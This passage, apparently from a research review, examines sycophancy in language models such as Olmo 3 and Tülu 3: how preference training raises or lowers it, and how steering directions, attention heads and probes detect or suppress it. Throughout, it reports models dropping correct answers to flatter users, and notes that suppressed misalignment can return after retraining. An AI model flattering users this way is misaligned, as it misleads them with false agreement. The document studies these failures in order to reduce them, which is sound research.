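The studies agree about Tülu 3, which became less sycophantic on all four tests. On SycEval's mathematics problems, when its first answer was wrong and the rebuttal gave the right one, it accepted the correction 43.3% of the time after SFT and 73.5% after DPO, so it did not simply become less likely to change its answers. Olmo 3's rate hardly changed (38.1% after SFT and 40.4% after DPO), but it accepted wrong answers more often.

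How each developer built its preference pairs is a good explanation for the contrast between the two models, since strong-over-weak pairs like Olmo 3's also made Tülu 3 give in more often to objections that name no answer. But this can't explain why Olmo 3's result varies so much between tests, because the tests used the same checkpoints.

The clearest difference between the tests is whether the user names an answer. In SycEval's original wording, the two weakest rebuttals name an answer when they come before the model's reply but not when they come after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, added a version that also names one after the reply. Naming the answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. Every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval names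 an answer, so their scores should resemble those from Blank and colleagues' second test more than those from the first. On that second test, Olmo 3 hardly changed during DPO.

Part of the reason is that Olmo 3 had little room to rise, since after SFT it already accepted nearly all the named answers and had a high medical score. But Tülu 3 did have room to rise, and its rate of accepting named answers still fell by nearly 12 points after DPO on strong-over-weak pairs.

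The teachers' own rates of sycophancy may explain this better. Blank and colleagues' theory predicts a student's sycophancy from the log-ratio of its teachers' rates. For the two Qwen3 teachers, the log-ratio is 3.1 on objections that name no answer, so the theory predicts a large rise. On objections that name a wrong answer, the two teachers give in about equally often. The log-ratio is $\ln(54.0/59.1)$, or −0.09, so the theory predicts almost no change. Tülu 3's fall of nearly 12 points is too big for such a small log-ratio to explain, and its official DPO stage produced a similar fall with different pairs, so something else in DPO probably contributed. Still, dropping one's own answer and adopting someone else's seem to be separate behaviours that the same training can move in opposite directions.

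The timing of the rebuttals may also hide part of an effect. Half of the SycEval rebuttals come before the model has answered, so it has no earlier answer to retract. If DPO affected only the other half, Olmo 3's 6.6-point rise in mathematics would mean a rise of about 13 points in that half. Yang and colleagues don't report the two halves separately. Gupta and colleagues found that, with naming held constant, timing changed the results by up to 33 points, and the direction of the change varied between models.

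The reply format can also affect how often a model gives in. Blank and colleagues end each objection with an instruction to answer with a letter only, and they limit the reply to ten tokens. In SycEval, the model can write up to 756 tokens and may notice, while reworking a problem, that its original answer was right. Gupta and colleagues found that even the position of a format instruction can matter. On multiple-choice questions, moving it from the objection to the original question raised one model's rate of giving in by 19.0 points and lowered another's by 7.8, although the wording of the two instructions also differed slightly. DPO could therefore have changed how Olmo 3 reacts to a letter-only instruction as well as how it reacts to disagreement.

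The studies also use different questions. Blank and colleagues use 1,000 easy questions that every model in their study answers correctly, while Yang and colleagues test each checkpoint on whichever questions it got right. If DPO helps a model solve harder problems, its test set would gain questions it may be less sure of, and it could give in more often without any change in how it treats users.

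### An experiment that could decide

Most of these explanations could be tested without new training because the checkpoints already exist. A test could use the mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions that both the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 answer correctly. It could independently vary whether the objection names an answer, whether it comes before or after the model's reply, and whether the model must answer briefly or can explain its answer. Comparing the two checkpoints on each question would remove the difference in difficulty.

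If the results conflict mainly because of whether the user names an answer, DPO should increase sycophancy whenever the user objects without offering one, including on math problems answered with full explanations. If the increase appears only when the model has to reply with a letter, the doubling is largely due to the test format. The test should also include questions the model first answered wrong, where the objection is justified, because a model that has learned to reconsider would change its answer more often there too.

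Running the full set of tests on the Tülu 3 versions that Blank and colleagues trained with strong-over-weak pairs would show whether the pattern comes from the pairs or the starting model. SmolLM3 offers another check because its preference data for reasoning mode also paired preferred responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, while its data for ordinary mode came from Tülu 3's preference mixture. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 only with reasoning switched off, and its SycEval score fell during preference training. If the teacher models are responsible, tests in which the user objects without naming an answer should be more likely to show a rise with reasoning switched on.

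## What a source in the data and a direction in the model each show

Fel and colleagues moved Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement anywhere between 0% and 90% by adding or subtracting one vector. Removing the preference pairs that looked most responsible hardly changed the rate. How a model carries out a behaviour is a separate question from what trained the model to do it, so the first result doesn't show that sycophancy is a surface trait that developers could switch off, nor does the second show that it is deeply rooted.

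### The argument from steerability

The argument that sycophancy is shallow has three steps. First, a single direction in the model can raise or lower it. Second, a behaviour that a single direction controls must depend on one small part of the model's computation. Third, developers can therefore remove that part, keep the rest of the model intact, and no longer worry about where the behaviour came from.

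The first step is less certain than the Olmo 3 result suggests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that steering makes a model sycophantic more easily than it restores independent answers. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier experiment on Llama 2 in which subtracting a sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy, as expected, but adding the vector also reduced it.

Even where steering works both ways, several training pressures may act through the same direction. Suppose raters who liked agreement, SFT examples full of apologies and a rubric that rewards social harmony each push the assistant's activations one unit towards telling the parent "You're right, it's Mercury". Subtracting three units cancels all three pushes, and the assistant says Jupiter again. The same would happen if the raters alone had contributed all three units, so steering can't show how many sources there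 were. It also leaves the labels, examples and rubric unchanged, and training another model on them can push it the same way. Yang and colleagues found a steerable direction in all three of their models, although preference training had raised one model's SycEval score and lowered the other two models' scores.

Conversely, a diffuse source doesn't show that the behaviour is deep, or that the model has a goal of pleasing people. In Geng and colleagues' work, thousands of pairs each carried a little of the signal for bold headings, and the model learned a crude formatting habit.

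A learned goal should also affect a model's behavior across situations. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on strong-over-weak pairs, it gave in more often to objections that named no answer but less often to objections that named one. A model that had learned to seek approval would presumably have given in more often to both kinds.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Different forms of sycophancy appear to have different directions in the model, which suggests that sycophancy is not one removable trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and simple facts to compute separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions throughout. The two agreement directions are almost parallel in the early layers (cosine about 0.99) and almost perpendicular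 by layer 25 (about 0.07), then partly realign from layer 30. The model apparently represents agreement in general first and only later distinguishes agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one.

They then added or subtracted each direction and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
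|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separate, since steering towards one mostly didn't raise the other. It is weaker evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate, because before steering the model already accepted essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. A vector that encouraged agreement of any kind would therefore have looked selective, raising sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement was already about as high as it could go. Similarly, a vector that discouraged all agreement would have lowered only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was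 already near zero.

TruthfulQA is a fairer test, because the unsteered model already agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For the genuine agreement direction, the corresponding ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement seem separable, but less cleanly than the table suggests.

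These results also explain how a single vector can seem to control sycophancy as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. That averaged direction can shift several behaviours at once even if the model handles them separately.

### A few attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that carry sycophantic agreement. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and trained probes to recognize when the model dropped a correct answer.

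A direction that detects sycophancy very accurately can be nearly useless for controlling it. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to) was 99.6% accurate, but steering with the probe's direction barely changed the rate of dropped answers (41.2% compared with 40.7%).

Steering a small set of heads in the middle layers worked better, lowering the rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, Gemma abandoned only four fewer correct answers with steering, which could easily be chance, while Llama abandoned 21 instead of 44. Steering the same heads in random directions also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7%. On a second benchmark, MMLU, steering lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as a system prompt asking it to be truthful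 did.

Some steered replies still sounded sycophantic but did not change a correct answer. When asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the steered Gemma opened with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", then repeated its correct answer.

### A circuit shared with lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the attention heads involved in sycophancy with those involved in judging whether a statement is true. The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?", with X either right or wrong. Pandey ranked every head by how much its output differed between the two cases, then ranked them again using true and false statements. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings.

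Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). The rise makes sense because Pandey chose the heads by comparing cases where the user was right with cases where the user was wrong. The heads therefore track whether the user is mistaken, and the model loses that information without them. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead compared different replies, so their direction tracks whether the model gives in to the user. Two papers can thus both identify a "sycophancy direction" and get opposite results from removing it. The effect also varies between models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong opinion, and silencing its shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points.

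Pandey then tested whether training against sycophancy changes this internal signal by running DPO on two models with 1,000 preference pairs. The chosen response corrected the user in the half of the pairs where the user was wrong, and agreed in the half where the user was right. A control run used the same prompts but randomly shuffled which response counted as chosen.

To measure the signal, Pandey trained a probe to detect when a user's stated answer was wrong, then tested whether the probe could also tell false statements from true ones. The probe scores in the table are AUCs, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

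| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy before training | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy after anti-sycophancy DPO | 2% | 28% |
| Probe score before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score after anti-sycophancy DPO | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score after DPO with shuffled labels | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Behaviour changed a great deal while the probe scores barely moved, and Pandey concludes that alignment training masks the circuit without removing it. But the probe measures whether the model registers a falsehood. An assistant needs that information to correct anyone, so finding it after training doesn't show that a hidden tendency to agree remains. Pandey also gives no sycophancy rate for the shuffled-label control, so the control helps to interpret the probe scores but not the fall in sycophancy.

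Other measurements suggest that the training did change the models' internal workings. Before DPO, deleting the sycophancy direction from Mistral slightly strengthened its separation of true from false statements, but after DPO the same deletion weakened it by 18%. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%. Deleting the direction raised the rate by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. The newer model seems to depend more on this direction to avoid sycophancy, so anything that disrupts it could bring sycophancy back.

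### Using a direction during training

A direction can also help correct the incentive. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a probe's sycophancy score from the reward. They scaled the penalty to vary 75% as much as the reward across responses to the same poem, so the original reward still counted for more. However, they only used the adjusted reward to choose among responses from a fixed model, and they acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

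Fel and colleagues built a direction into DPO itself. Their method penalizes the model for *relying* on sycophancy when it ranks the two responses in a pair. Let $s$ be the margin by which the model favours the chosen response, $z$ the activations at one layer and $v$ the sycophancy direction. The extra loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla s\cdot v)\,(z\cdot v)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activations moved along $v$, and the second measures how far along $v$ they already lie. If the margin rises by 2 for each unit along $v$ and the activations lie 1.5 units along it, the product is 3 and the penalty is $9\lambda$. The penalty is zero if the margin doesn't depend on $v$, even if the model still represents sycophancy.

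With this penalty and the same preference data, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 made nearly all of DPO's usual gains on general benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed at about the SFT level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preference data can therefore act through a direction that researchers can block, even when no filter could find the sycophancy signal in the data. This supports part of the argument from steerability, since blocking the direction did little damage. It also supports the objection, because the same pairs still make a model more sycophantic without the penalty.

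### Remove the direction, then resume training

A more decisive experiment would remove the direction from a sycophantic model, resume training on the same kind of data with the same reward, and test whether sycophancy returns. One could delete the direction at every layer of the DPO version of Olmo 3. That model already ranks most of its training pairs correctly, so if it were trained on them again, sycophancy might stay low just because the model had little left to learn. The resumed run should therefore use fresh pairs from the same two Qwen3 teachers.

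Two controls would help to interpret a return of sycophancy. Deleting a random direction would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the network. Resuming training with pairs from two equally sycophantic teachers would show whether further training restores the behaviour even without the original incentive.

If sycophancy returns while the deletion is still in place, researchers should examine how the retrained model produces it as well as measure its rate. They should compute a new direction from that model and compare it with the old one. They could also repeat the run with the later layers frozen to find where the new pathway forms.

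Fel and colleagues analyze this situation in a simple linear model. Just after an exact deletion, the model starts to rebuild its use of the deleted feature at a rate of about

$$\lVert Pw\rVert\,\beta$$

where $Pw$ is the part of the output weights that the deletion leaves intact, and $\beta$ measures how much the feature would improve predictions on the training data. A feature that is twice as useful returns twice as fast, and one with a $\beta$ of zero has nothing to drive it back. The outcome for sycophancy may therefore depend on whether it helps the model fit the preference pairs or is only a by-product of learning something else from them.

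No published study appears to have run this exact experiment on sycophancy, but several have run similar ones on other behaviours. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized a set of internal features linked to emergent misalignment. With enough further training on the same data, the misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze every layer after the penalized one, which suggests that the earlier layers had come to represent it in a different way.

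*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same effect to make refusals more robust. It deletes every refusal direction found so far while training continues, so the model has to develop a new one. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) alternated between deleting features linked to deception and retraining the model, which could shift the function back onto features that earlier rounds had supposedly removed.

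Fel and colleagues saw such rerouting in an image classifier. They trained it on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, then penalized its use of the background. When they kept the penalized direction fixed, the network moved the background information to a different direction. After they used a method that erased the information more thoroughly, linear probes could no longer read the background at that layer, but a nonlinear probe still could, and linear probes could read it again within two layers.

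In the sycophancy experiment, by contrast, a fixed direction was enough to keep the rate down. Some rerouting happened early in training and then levelled off. One plausible reason is that the background perfectly predicted the right answer in the bird photographs, while backing down under pressure does little to help a model rank preference pairs that almost never include it. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses was nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy direction (cosine below 0.1). If this explanation is right, sycophancy might not return quickly on Olmo 3's data, but it should return faster under a reward that directly favours agreement. However, the experiment prevented sycophancy from growing, and removing it once it is established might have different results.

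### What each finding implies for repair

Someone who has found a direction but no source can edit activations. This takes effect at once and needs no retraining, which makes it useful when a released model is causing harm. However, it may reduce only one kind of sycophancy, and later fine-tuning could undo it. An edit can also make a model stubborn, so any such edit should be tested for changes in the model's ordinary updating on evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* ran this test on two open models after setting weights that support sycophancy to zero.

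Relabelling makes sense when attribution points to identifiable labels and a retraining test confirms that they matter. It works poorly for strong-over-weak pairs because reversing their labels also makes the model less accurate. For those pairs, it is better to choose teachers with similar rates of sycophancy. New data also don't fix a model already trained on the old data, so the developer has to repeat the preference training from an earlier checkpoint.

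If the reward model or rubric scores agreement too highly, the developer should change it before training anything else, because every policy optimized against it is pushed toward agreement. The agreement penalty from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is one way to do this. A probe inside the reward model could serve as the detector this penalty needs, provided the probe still works after a policy has trained against it. Fel and colleagues' penalty is more useful when the data are valuable for other reasons and nobody can find the part that causes the problem. It requires a direction that controls the behaviour as well as detecting it, and Genadi and colleagues' results show that a highly accurate probe may not provide one.
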